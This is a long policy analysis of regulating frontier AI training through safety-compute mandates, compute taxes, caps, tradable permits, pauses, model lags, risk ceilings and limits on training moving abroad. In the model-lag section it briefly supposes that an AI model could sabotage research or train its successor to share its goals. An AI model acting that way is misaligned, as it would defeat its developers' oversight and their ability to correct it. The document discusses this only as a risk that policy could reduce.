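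Outsiders have tried to judge developers' priorities from what they publish. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the output of three companies. It counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project, which its author calls its biggest fault. A mandate based on the number of publications would have the same fault and would reward developers for splitting their results across more publications.

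Companies may be disclosing more privately than publicly. The AI Futures Project reports that many companies have begun sharing information relevant to risk with METR.

### Publication as a check on relabelling

The label "safety research" is hard to police because a lot of research serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent dangerous behaviour, but it also improves the product. Developers also know far more about such work than regulators do.

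The AI Futures Project would avoid the argument by making developers publish whatever they do with the safety compute. Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million, and its result would be worth $30 million to the developer if kept secret but perhaps only $4 million if rivals could read it. The developer would then do better running the experiment on its capability compute, where it can keep the result secret, and using the safety compute for work it doesn't mind sharing. Auditors would only need to check that the developer had published everything it did with the safety compute.

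This deterrent is weaker when a result mainly helps the developer's own models, or when rivals need months to copy it. It can also fail under a very tight capability limit, because a developer with only 5 percent of its compute left for secret work might accept sharing a discovery rather than not making it at all.

Publication can also make the safety research worse. If a developer has to reveal all its code, it may keep its newest models and algorithms out of safety experiments, so researchers would study systems that differ from the dangerous ones. Foreign competitors can also read the results. The AI Futures Project would therefore require publication only of safety research while the United States is acting alone, but it favours publishing all AI research under an international agreement.

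As a compromise, the proposal would have developers publish all results and most of their code. They could withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, for instance, and could ask auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress on capabilities became public. The spending floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if developers spent it all on capability research. The government would adjust the rules until they produced useful safety work, then raise the floor to about 25 percent.

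The AI Futures Project considers another design nearly as good, in which the research stays secret. Auditors would confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the developer would gain by using the findings in stronger models. The government would then adjust the floor for those gains. Secrecy lets the experiments use the newest code, but this design requires the difficult judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

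### A faster race with more safety research

Even if all the work is genuine, a mandate may lead developers to speed up. Gan tests this by raising the fixed 5 percent safety share of all three developers in his racing model. The table gives the results, along with a calculation from his equations of what would happen if developers did not respond:

| Safety share (%) | Research share developers choose (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) | Chance if research stayed at 50% (%) | Chance under a common rule on research (%) |
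|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 65 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 75 | 53.6 | 46 | 4.1 |

Requiring a 25 percent safety share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. The chance would have fallen to about 46 percent if developers had kept their old research share, so the faster race undoes about a quarter of the potential reduction. Developers speed up because doing so has become less dangerous, as they do when safety research becomes more productive.

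Real developers would probably take less compute from customers than developers in the model do. In the model, developers earn nothing from customers during the race, so they lose nothing by cutting customers' compute. With 25 percent of compute in safety and 75 percent in capability research, customers get none. Real developers need the revenue and could not go that far, though they could still take some compute from free users or raise prices.

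A customer floor like the one the AI Futures Project proposes would block this response. Defining the safety share as a proportion of research compute would at least partly block it, because a developer that increased its capability research would also have to increase its safety research.

### Who gives up the compute

A mandate can make training safer without slowing it if the compute for safety research comes from serving customers. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan mainly asks whether this is better than taking the compute from capability research. He considers a single developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. With that split, as in his racing model, the developer needs 18 months to reach the final level of capability, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way.

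A regulator then caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Within this cap, customers can give up enough compute to raise the safety share to 14.8 percent for the whole period. The chance of catastrophe falls to 58 percent, and every new model still arrives on its original date.

Taking the compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for the extra compute that becomes available when the developer reaches the final level and no longer needs capability research. Gan finds that the compute for extra safety work should come from customers' share if they can use more than 63.5 percent of the developer's compute after that point. Below this threshold, some should come from capability research too. For example,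 if customers could never use more than 45 percent, the best constant split would cut capability research's share to 40.7 percent. The chance of catastrophe would be 55 percent, with a delay of a little over a month.

The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how much compute goes to research at the start. Gan finds that when research gets more than 64 percent, taking compute from capability research always does less harm than taking it from customers, because losing one percentage point then slows research less. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so he concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. The threshold also depends on how quickly customers'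 benefit from extra compute diminishes, which nobody has measured well.

In Gan's main case, the timing of safety work matters more than the source of its funding. If customers fund the work but the developer does most of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent instead of 58, with the same loss to customers. Knowledge gained early helps protect throughout the later danger, and customers lose less when there are fewer chips and models are weaker. The best schedule he finds starts with more than a third of compute going to safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the advance in capabilities.

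The AI Futures Project would do the opposite, starting the requirement at 5 percent and raising it to 25. It wants to test the publication rules first, which is a good reason to run the trial before the dangerous period begins. Spending more early could also be a mistake if stronger models make safety research much more productive. In Gan's model, that productivity would have to more than triple over the period to justify raising safety's share relative to customers' share.

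Gan also tests rules that a regulator must fix before it knows how well safety research works. If safety research has no effect on capabilities, the fixed share comes within 0.3 percentage points of the best choice the regulator could have made with full knowledge. If safety research also advances capabilities, a fixed share can leave the chance of catastrophe 5.9 points higher than necessary in his main case. The regulator would therefore gain more from learning how much safety research speeds up capability research than from learning how productive safety research is. Auditors who check for relabelling would collect some of this evidence.

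### Penalties and rewards

Governments could also pay for safety work instead of requiring it. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compare penalizing unsafe development with rewarding safe development. In their model, developers compete in pairs and gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. A safe developer pays a safety cost each round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and advances at a higher speed s, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

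Han and colleagues find that when the prize for finishing is large, the outcome depends on the probability of a disaster and on s, the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones. If unsafe developers are 50 percent faster (s = 1.5), developers choose safety without any incentive when the probability of a disaster is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, they tend to choose unsafe development, even though they would all be better off if everyone chose safety. Below 33 percent, developers as a group gain from taking the risk.

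Penalties help when the probability of disaster is in the middle range, but below that range they can slow development that would have been worth the risk. At a disaster probability of 20 percent, two unsafe developers finish 50 percent faster and keep their gains 80 percent of the time, so together they expect about 20 percent more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues call the loss from penalties in such cases "over-regulation". Rewards avoid this loss because they speed up safe developers instead of slowing down unsafe ones.

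This conclusion does not apply well to catastrophes. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also killed members of the public, a 20 percent chance of disaster would be far too high, and the range in which penalties are harmful would shrink or disappear.

In the model, rival developers penalize and reward each other, though Jensen and colleagues describe these penalties and rewards as government taxes and subsidies. A safe developer might report a rival's misconduct or share staff with another safe company, and either would slow it down somewhat. A government tax would not slow safe developers like this, so it could work better than the penalties in the model. A subsidy would make safe developers faster, which would work against a government trying to slow training.

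## Taxes compared with caps, pauses and tradable permits

A government that wants developers to use half as much compute can tax compute at 100 percent, which would halve its use if the price elasticity is 1, or it can order the cut directly. If it knew the elasticity, it could get the same result either way. But nobody has measured the elasticity for frontier training, and the two methods can turn out very differently:

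| Price elasticity | Compute left after a 100% tax | Price at which developers would choose half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 10 times the untaxed price |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 25% | 1.4 times |

The tax therefore leaves the amount of compute uncertain, while the cap leaves the cost uncertain. At an elasticity of 0.3, a developer under the cap would pay about ten times the normal price for one more unit of compute.

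### Weitzman's rule

The economist Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which of these uncertainties does more damage. He considers an activity that benefits society but costs companies money, such as cleaning the air. For AI, the activity would be restraint, measured in units of compute that developers give up. Its benefit is the expected harm it prevents, and its cost is the profit developers lose. The government must choose a price or a quantity before it knows the cost, and live with the result until it can revise its choice. The advantage of a tax over a cap, in expected net benefit, is:

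σ²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²)

Here C″ is how quickly the cost of giving up one more unit rises as developers give up more. B″ is how quickly the benefit changes, and it is normally negative because each further unit given up brings less benefit. The variance σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit. A positive result favours a tax and a negative one favours a cap. The formula is exact if C″ and B″ are constant and an approximation otherwise.

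The formula subtracts a loss from a gain. Under a tax, developers give up less compute when restraint is expensive and more when it is cheap, which saves σ² ÷ (2C″). But the amount of restraint then varies, which costs society −B″σ² ÷ (2C″²). If σ² and C″ are both 1, the saving is 0.5. With B″ at −0.5, the loss is 0.25, so the tax is better by 0.25. With B″ at −3, the loss is 1.5, so the formula gives −1 and the cap is better.

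Weitzman's example of a steep benefit is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so the government should order the flights rather than offer a price and see how many pilots respond. According to Weitzman (2019), *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, the same rule applies when several countries affect one another and each chooses its own instrument, as long as their uncertainties are independent.

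### Danger that begins at an unknown level

AI would resemble the rescue if danger began suddenly at a known amount of compute. The last unit of restraint needed to stay below that amount would be extremely valuable, and any more would add little. A cap just below that amount would then be the obvious choice.

But nobody knows where the danger begins. Suppose it is equally likely to begin anywhere between 0 and 100 units of compute, and that crossing that level creates a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, or $10 billion of expected harm. Each unit has a 1 percent chance of being the one that crosses the level, so each adds $100 million of expected harm. This figure is the same for every unit, so B″ is zero. With σ² and C″ at 1, the formula gives +0.5, which favours a tax.

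If tests then showed that the danger begins between 49 and 51 units, the first 49 units would add no expected harm and the next two would add $5 billion each. A cap of 49 units would now be better than any flat tax. Learning where a threshold lies can therefore shift the advantage from a tax to a cap.

The choice hardly matters if the loss is as large as in the earlier extinction example, because the tax would then be $80 billion per unit and would work as a ban.

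Models can also become more capable under a fixed cap on compute. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a danger that begins at 49 units of compute today would begin at about 14 a year later. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, just as it would have to keep raising a tax.

### A tax that follows the harm

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman assumes a flat tax rate, when a government could make the tax bill equal to the expected harm at each level of activity. The company would then weigh the full expected harm against its own profit, which it knows better than the government does.

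Suppose a training run of 10^27 calculations has an expected harm of $1 billion, a run three times as large has an expected harm of $10 billion, and the government taxes each run by the amount of its expected harm. A developer that expects to earn an extra $5 billion from the larger run would choose the smaller one, because the larger one adds $9 billion of tax. A developer that expects to earn an extra $15 billion would choose the larger one. A flat tax of $1 billion per 10^27 calculations would add only $2 billion to the first developer's bill, so it would choose the larger run and society would lose $4 billion. A cap of 10^27 calculations would stop the second developer from choosing the larger run, and society would miss a net gain of $6 billion.

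Kaplow and Shavell point out that a cap is an extreme tax schedule, with a charge of zero up to the limit and infinity beyond it, and harm rarely follows that pattern. Their proposed schedule, which matches the tax to the harm, also needs less information than a well-chosen cap or flat tax, because the government has to estimate the harm but not the company's costs.

Weitzman set such schedules aside because they are expensive to draw up and hard to understand. Kaplow and Shavell answer that people already pay income tax on a schedule of rising rates. Complexity is an even weaker objection when the tax applies to a few frontier developers with large tax departments.

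A stronger objection is that harm and profit may be linked. Kaplow and Shavell assume they usually aren't, since the way a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the cost of a filter. In AI, the same discovery can make a training run both more profitable and more dangerous. Developers facing a flat tax could then train more when they should train less. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that such a link favours a cap over a flat tax, but maintain that a suitably adjusted tax schedule would still be better than either.

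Competition also complicates a tax. If the danger of one developer's training depends on what the others do, that developer's tax rate has to depend on their compute too. The developer would learn its exact rate only at the end of each period, when the tax office had added up everyone's use.

Combining simple tools can come close to a full schedule. Kaplow and Shavell credit Roberts and Spence with showing in 1976 that a flat tax combined with a quantity limit is better than either alone. In the earlier example, a government might tax each of the first 49 units of compute and forbid any more. Some hybrids instead let companies exceed the limit for a high fee, which protects them from ruinous costs. That would be risky for AI, because a rich developer might pay the fee and carry out the most dangerous training run.

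### Planning for the worst case

Kaplow and Shavell's tax gives the best result on average. A government that doesn't know who causes the harm or what developers will learn may instead want the best result it can guarantee.

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, studies a government that knows the demand for a product and the average harm per unit, but not which buyers cause the harm. A ceiling on each buyer's use gives the best worst-case outcome, even though the government could choose any tax schedule.

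Suppose two developers use one unit of compute each, and the average harm is $5 billion per unit. The first developer would pay up to $10 billion for its unit and the second up to $3 billion. A tax of $5 billion per unit stops only the second. If the second developer causes all the harm, the tax removes all $10 billion of it, but if the first does, it removes none. A cap of half a unit each removes $5 billion of harm in either case.

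In Kang's analysis, a flat tax is the best policy if the government knows that the buyers with the strongest demand do less harm per unit. The opposite seems more likely in frontier AI, because developers that want the most compute usually want it for the most capable models. Kang's result would then favour a ceiling. But his paper is not about AI, and he assumes many small buyers rather than a few companies that watch one another.

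Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, add that a developer may learn about the dangers privately while it works. In their model, the rule that does best in the worst case is a fixed entry fee, no further charge for research, and a hard limit on how far the research can go. Below the limit, the developer stops only if it learns something discouraging, and the government, which is more cautious, would want to stop then too.

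A tax on each unit of research can do very badly in the worst case. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its technology has a fatal flaw. Each time the developer scales up without an accident, it becomes slightly more confident that the technology is safe and pays the tax to continue. Society bears more of the harm than the developer does, so it would be better off if the developer stopped much earlier. A hard limit prevents this problem because the developer cannot pay to exceed it.

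A permanent limit would also block a technology that turned out to be safe. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) therefore study a limit that changes with time and evidence. They distinguish learning by doing, where people discover a technology's effects by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, where evidence arrives over time. Scaling up can be irreversible, but waiting delays the benefits.

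Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit caps how far a developer can scale up in each period. For example, a government might allow training compute to grow 2.5-fold in the first year, then fourfold if tests are reassuring or not at all if they reveal a serious danger. The government sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. A developer that knows more can go slower, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never makes the government worse off in their model.

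They also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the government a reason to abandon it later. A promise to raise taxes sharply next year, for instance, may not influence a developer that expects the government to change its mind. The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

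These models reach different conclusions from Kaplow and Shavell's mainly because they rank policies by their worst-case results instead of their average results. Kang's model holds the average harm fixed, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's holds fixed the initial chance that the technology is harmful, so neither assumes that AI will kill everyone. Still, a government that plans for the worst pattern of harm or learning will sometimes forbid training that would have been worthwhile. The speed-limit model also has only one developer and gives no value to tax revenue, which removes one of the main attractions of a tax.

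### Permits that developers can trade

A government can set a total limit on training compute and let developers buy and sell permits to use it. If one developer's last unit of compute is worth $10 million to it and another's is worth $4 million, both gain when the second sells a permit to the first for $7 million. Total compute stays the same, but the unit goes to the developer that values it more.

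In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), Joel Christoph proposes a permit system for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute these runs use and auction permits for it. The regulator would also adjust how many permits each developer needs per unit of compute, based on independent evaluations of the developer's safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating. Some of the auction revenue would fund testing and auditing in countries that lack them.

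Suppose a regulator caps assessed risk by issuing 100 permits. Developer A has good safeguards and needs one permit per unit of compute, while developer B needs two. A buys 60 permits and uses 60 units, and B buys 40 and uses 20. If B improves its safeguards enough to need only one permit per unit, it can run the same compute with 20 fewer permits, saving $1 billion at a price of $50 million each. Or it can keep all 40 and double its compute, which raises the total from 80 units to 100. The permits reward safety like a risk levy, but total compute can grow as safeguards improve, so the cap fixes the amount of assessed risk and not the length of the delay.

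Trading can also increase the danger. The developer that pays the most for permits may already be in the lead, and one training run that uses 100 units of compute could be more dangerous than two that use 50 each. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when the regulated activities are not perfect substitutes. If the harm from one developer's compute doesn't depend on how much the others use, tradable permits are never the best choice. A regulator could reduce the danger by limiting how many permits one developer may hold, but that would also reduce the gains from trade.

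A cap-and-trade system can have goals other than slowing training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes one to make AI more efficient, reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete. It targets the computation developers use to run finished models. If developers needed less computation for this, they could move the spare chips to capability research, which might speed up training.

The paper also describes two common ways to hand out permits for free. Under grandfathering, a company receives permits for a fixed fraction of its past use, such as 90 percent. A developer that expected this rule would have a reason to use as much compute as possible before it took effect. Under benchmarking, a company receives permits in proportion to its output, at a rate set by a standard for efficient production. A benchmark for compute per answer would encourage efficient models but let total compute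 grow with the number of answers. Auctioning a fixed number of permits would avoid both problems.

The European Union handed out too many permits when it launched its carbon market in 2005, so the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Other climate policies and changes in industry contributed to that fall. The early crash is clearer evidence that a cap does little when it is higher than what companies would have used anyway.

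An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it expects training compute to grow fivefold in a year and issues permits for fourfold growth. If developers stop making training runs longer, growth could fall to about 3.6-fold on the earlier estimate, and the permits would be worth nothing. A tax would still raise the price of compute. The regulator could combine the two by setting a minimum price at its permit auctions, which would act like a tax whenever the cap was too high.

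### A pause, a model lag and a risk ceiling

The AI Futures Project proposes several direct limits on developers, including the compute floors for customers and safety research. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which frontier developers could use their compute only to serve outside customers. The group thinks the US government could impose such a pause with little preparation.

Under a pause, auditors would only have to check whether a developer was doing anything else with its chips, whereas a tax on calculations requires an accurate total. Weitzman made a similar point about pollution, arguing that a price can be at a serious disadvantage when a pass-or-fail test is easy but exact measurement is difficult. During a pause, developers could still build up training data for later use and find ways to run models more efficiently.

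Another option is to make developers wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. The public would often get a new model before developers could use it to help build its successor, which would give society more time to react. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

The lag slows progress most when models are improving fastest. If they improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as useful as a new one, so people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have less reason to oppose the rule. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. Exempting safety work would make research safer but also give developers a loophole.

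The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term option is a ceiling on assessed risk, enforced with the help of outside assessors. Its example is a 1 percent chance per company per month of an existential catastrophe. Converted to an hourly rate, this is about 14,000 times the limit that US aviation regulators set for catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour. The group calls its own figure enormously high. The figure reflects the group's estimate of what the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead, not a level of risk that people would normally accept.

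Under this ceiling, a developer at 0.9 percent would have no reason to become safer, while one at 1.1 percent would have to reduce its risk however rich it was. A risk levy rewards every improvement but lets a rich developer pay to remain dangerous. A government could use both, with a levy below the ceiling and a prohibition above it.

### Promising both safety and speed

A government might want to limit both risk and delay, for instance to stay ahead of a foreign rival. Gan studies whether a government can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development before it knows how productive safety research will be. As in his racing model, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, he assumes that advancing at full speed to AI that surpasses top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

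The ceiling on hazard is about 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, so the advance can take at most 30 months. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so developers would have to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all compute in safety research, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, reaching the ceiling takes more than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

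Gan's solution is for developers to put all their compute into safety research for the first 12 months. Compute quadruples over that year, so an eighth of the new total equals half of the original. Developers can then use that eighth to follow their original development path, reaching each level of capability exactly a year late, and put the rest into safety research.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Gan has not established whether any rule works between 57 and 69 percent. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

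Customers' early losses are much more severe than that average, because they get no service for the first 30 months. The five-year figure looks modest only because services would be worth much more in the later years. A real developer would lose its revenue long before then and might go bankrupt. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a shorter learning period of 7.5 months would be enough. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would again be about 8 percent. Measuring the productivity of safety research could therefore greatly reduce customers' losses.

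Gan compares his rules to Weitzman's price and quantity controls. A risk ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary, while a rule that fixes how developers divide their compute sets the dates and lets the risk vary. One version of the ceiling would delay development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter of it.

If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers would spend longer with dangerous models. A 21-month model lag would raise it by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, because developers would wait while models were still weak and then use the accumulated compute to pass through the dangerous levels faster. That benefit could disappear if faster progress were itself more dangerous.

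The accumulated compute also shortens the delay from a pause. By Gan's equations, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the final level by only about five months if developers resumed research with half their compute. The government would have to restrict research after the pause too to keep the full 12-month delay.

Gan assumes that developers obey the rule, that compute grows at the same rate regardless, and that the danger ends when developers reach the final level. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were lower and the government lowered the ceiling in proportion, the productivity limits would not change.

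### Choosing between the tools

The tools differ in what the government can be sure of and what it has to find out:

| Tool | Certainty of delay | Cost | Information needed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Low | Known for each unit of compute | Expected harm and total compute | Yes |
| Fixed cap on compute | High for compute, lower for capability | Uncertain, possibly very high | Each developer's compute and where danger begins | No |
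| Tradable permits | As for a cap, unless permits depend on risk | Usually lower than under a fixed cap | As for a cap, plus trades and any risk ratings | Yes, at auction |
| Pause | High while it lasts | High for research | Whether anyone is training | No |
| Nine-month model lag | Low | Low if models improve slowly | Which models do AI research | No |
| Risk ceiling | Low | Depends on how well safety research works | Each developer's risk | No |
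| Adaptive speed limit | Moderate, as the limit can change | Growth forgone in each period | New evidence of danger | No |

A tax is a poor way to guarantee a particular delay. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the earlier formula implies that a one-year delay needs a tax of about 124 percent if the elasticity is 2, 400 percent if it is 1, and 21,000 percent if it is 0.3. A government that set a 400 percent tax could therefore get a delay of anywhere from under four months to two years. If it needs a year to secure data centres or test a new defence, it should limit training directly.

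A tax is better than a pause or a fixed cap for each company when the government wants to discourage the least valuable training without deciding which experiments are least valuable. Developers would cut those experiments first to reduce their tax. A fixed cap might stop a valuable project at one company and leave a wasteful one running at another, while a pause would stop both projects.

Auctioned permits can raise as much as a tax. If the price elasticity of demand for compute is 1, a developer with a $50 billion budget that faces a 100 percent tax would spend $25 billion on compute and pay $25 billion to the government. If the government auctioned permits for half the compute the developer would buy untaxed, the developer would bid the same $25 billion. With a lower elasticity, the permits would raise more than the tax, because developers would be less willing to cut their compute and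 would bid more for each permit.

A government could start with a tax and switch to a cap as evidence arrives. While it has little idea how much compute is dangerous, a tax that rises with compute would discourage the largest runs without relying on a single threshold. If tests showed that a dangerous level was close, a hard cap would be safer. The tax office would by then have records of each developer's compute, so the government could impose the cap without first building a new measurement system.

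## Preventing training from moving abroad

If the United States taxed training, an American developer could train in Canada instead, or a Chinese rival could advance while the American developer slowed down. Congress can remove the advantage of moving to Canada by writing the tax carefully, but it can't make a Chinese company pay for training in China.

### Why training moves easily

Developers have good reasons to serve customers from nearby data centres. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, lists reliability, quick responses and laws that require companies to process data in a particular country. These reasons matter much less for training, because no customer is waiting for an answer. The finished model is a file, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry one with 1 trillion two-byte parameters across a border in under half an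 hour.

Faivre and Cen point out that companies can't relocate consumption as easily as computation, which they see as an advantage of taxing AI services where people use them. But like the token tax, a consumption tax would miss most of a frontier developer's compute.

Some training could move abroad without new construction. Suppose an American developer trains in Texas and serves European customers from Finland. If the tax covers training in the United States but not serving customers, the developer can train in Finland and serve the Europeans from Texas. Each answer would arrive about a tenth of a second later, which a chatbot user would hardly notice. European data laws would prevent some of these swaps, and many foreign sites are too small for a frontier training run.

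Larger foreign sites are planned. Google announced in September 2026 that it would invest €13 billion in Finland over two years, although IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) notes that part of this is for clean energy and local partnerships. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reports that Meta and Anthropic have plans in Canada. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* reports that Anthropic would also be the main tenant of a proposed data centre in Queensland.

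### What holds it back

The largest data centres take about two years to build, and a developer building one abroad would also have to wait for chips that other buyers want. If it had long contracts at home, it would have to keep paying for capacity it no longer used.

Expensive electricity does little to stop developers from moving training abroad, because it is a small part of the cost of training. Finding a grid connection large enough for a frontier data centre is a much bigger obstacle.

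Security is another reason for American companies to keep training in the United States. A foreign government could seize the chips, and spies could find it easier to steal a model from a site outside American protection. But keeping everything in one country is also risky. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, told ABC News that this risk is partly why American companies are looking abroad.

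Local opposition is making the United States less attractive for data centres. Voters favoured limits on them in 52 of the 53 ballot measures that Bragg's article counts for 2026. In November, Loudoun County, Virginia, paused final decisions on some data-centre applications for up to a year. Residents abroad object too, and the Queensland project drew 595 public submissions that opposed it or asked for a delay.

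### When moving pays

Suppose a developer uses compute that costs $2 billion a year at home. Abroad, the same compute costs 8 percent more, or $160 million a year. The move also costs $600 million once, for unused contracts, extra security and relocating staff. Spread over five years without interest, that is another $120 million a year, so the total extra cost is $280 million. The developer breaks even at a tax of 14 percent:

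break-even tax rate = extra yearly cost abroad ÷ yearly cost of compute at home

| Tax rate at home | Yearly tax if the developer stays ($ million) | Yearly extra cost abroad ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60 | 280 | Stay |
| 11% | 220 | 280 | Stay |
| 20% | 400 | 280 | Move |
| 100% | 2,000 | 280 | Move |

All these costs are invented, but they suggest that Senator Wyden's tax (3 percent in the earlier examples) and Senator Gallego's (about 11 percent once operators pass it on) might not drive much training abroad. A tax high enough to noticeably slow training probably would. Faivre and Cen warn that companies often respond to such taxes by relocating all at once instead of gradually reducing the taxed activity.

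The break-even rate also limits how much a tax can slow a developer that is free to move. In this example, the developer's costs can't rise by more than 14 percent, whatever the tax rate. With an elasticity of 1 and fivefold annual growth in training compute, a 14 percent increase would delay the developer by about one month. A 100 percent tax that the developer could not escape would delay it by about five months.

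A developer that expects Congress to repeal the tax soon has less reason to leave. If it could use the foreign site for only one year before repeal, that year's tax savings would have to cover the whole $600 million, and the break-even rate would rise to 38 percent. A tax would also work better in its first two years, before new foreign sites were ready.

### Charging where the data centre stands

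Most of the taxes and bills described earlier apply to data centres in only one state or country, which gives developers a reason to move training elsewhere. Faivre and Cen note that less training would move if governments coordinated.

Economists have studied the same problem with carbon prices, which can drive steel and cement production to countries without them. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 studies, mostly based on economic models, and found that increases in other countries offset an average of 14 percent of the emissions cut. With a charge on imports, the average was 6 percent.

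These are predictions, whereas Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked at actual trade in the early years of the European Union's carbon market and found no evidence that it had caused leakage. But permits were cheap then, and the factories most likely to leave got most of theirs free. Governments still pay some industries to stay. In 2025, 15 member states spent €6.9 billion compensating companies for the carbon costs in their electricity bills, according to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*.

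Leakage from a compute tax could well be higher than 14 percent. A model costs almost nothing to ship, unlike steel, and developers replace their chips every few years, while a steelworks lasts for decades. The carbon price has also usually been small compared with the value of a factory's output, while a 100 percent compute tax would double a developer's largest cost.

Restrictions on chip sales have already moved some compute across borders. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not buy the chips, but they could rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the lost purchases these rentals replaced. The case shows that developers will use foreign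 data centres when they have a strong enough reason, although a ban is a stronger reason than most taxes.

### Charging when the chip is sold

A tax on every advanced chip, wherever it will be installed, would remove the tax incentive to move training abroad. Only a few companies design such chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. If Nvidia owed the same tax on a chip for Texas as on a chip for Finland, a developer would save no tax by training in Finland.

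An American import tariff on chips would encourage companies to move training abroad. It would raise the cost of a data centre in Texas but not one in Finland, because a chip that goes from Taiwan to Finland never passes through American customs. To tax the chips in both places, the United States would have to charge the American companies that design them.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports from any state. The 15 percent fee on some chips sold to China, which President Trump agreed with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in August 2025, looks like such a tax. Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) reports that a statute also forbids the government to charge for an export licence. Clark Packard of the Cato Institute nevertheless thinks the deal is probably legal. He cites a 1918 Supreme Court ruling that a general income tax may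 include profits from exports, and adds that chips shipped from Taiwan may not count as American exports. That argument could help Congress tax foreign sales too, though courts have not tested it on a chip tax.

Google designs its own AI chips and trains with them, so the law would have to put a price on chips that a company makes for itself.

Chinese chip makers are a bigger problem, because an American tax would not apply to them. If a 100 percent tax doubled the price of Nvidia's chips in Malaysia, a Chinese chip would become the better buy if it offered just over half as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's before the tax. The tax would then help China's chip industry and leave training on Chinese chips untaxed. With a 10 percent tax, the Chinese chip would have to offer at least 91 percent as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's before the tax, so few buyers would switch.

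### Charging by ownership

The United States could instead tax a developer according to who owns it. An American developer would then owe the same tax on calculations in Finland as in Texas, including those on rented chips.

American export controls already depend partly on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, wherever the subsidiary is located. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

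In November 2026, BIS extended the approach from chip sales to chip rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It counts linked data centres together and includes access through an intermediary. Data centres that already rent out more than the 12 million units have 90 days to get a licence.

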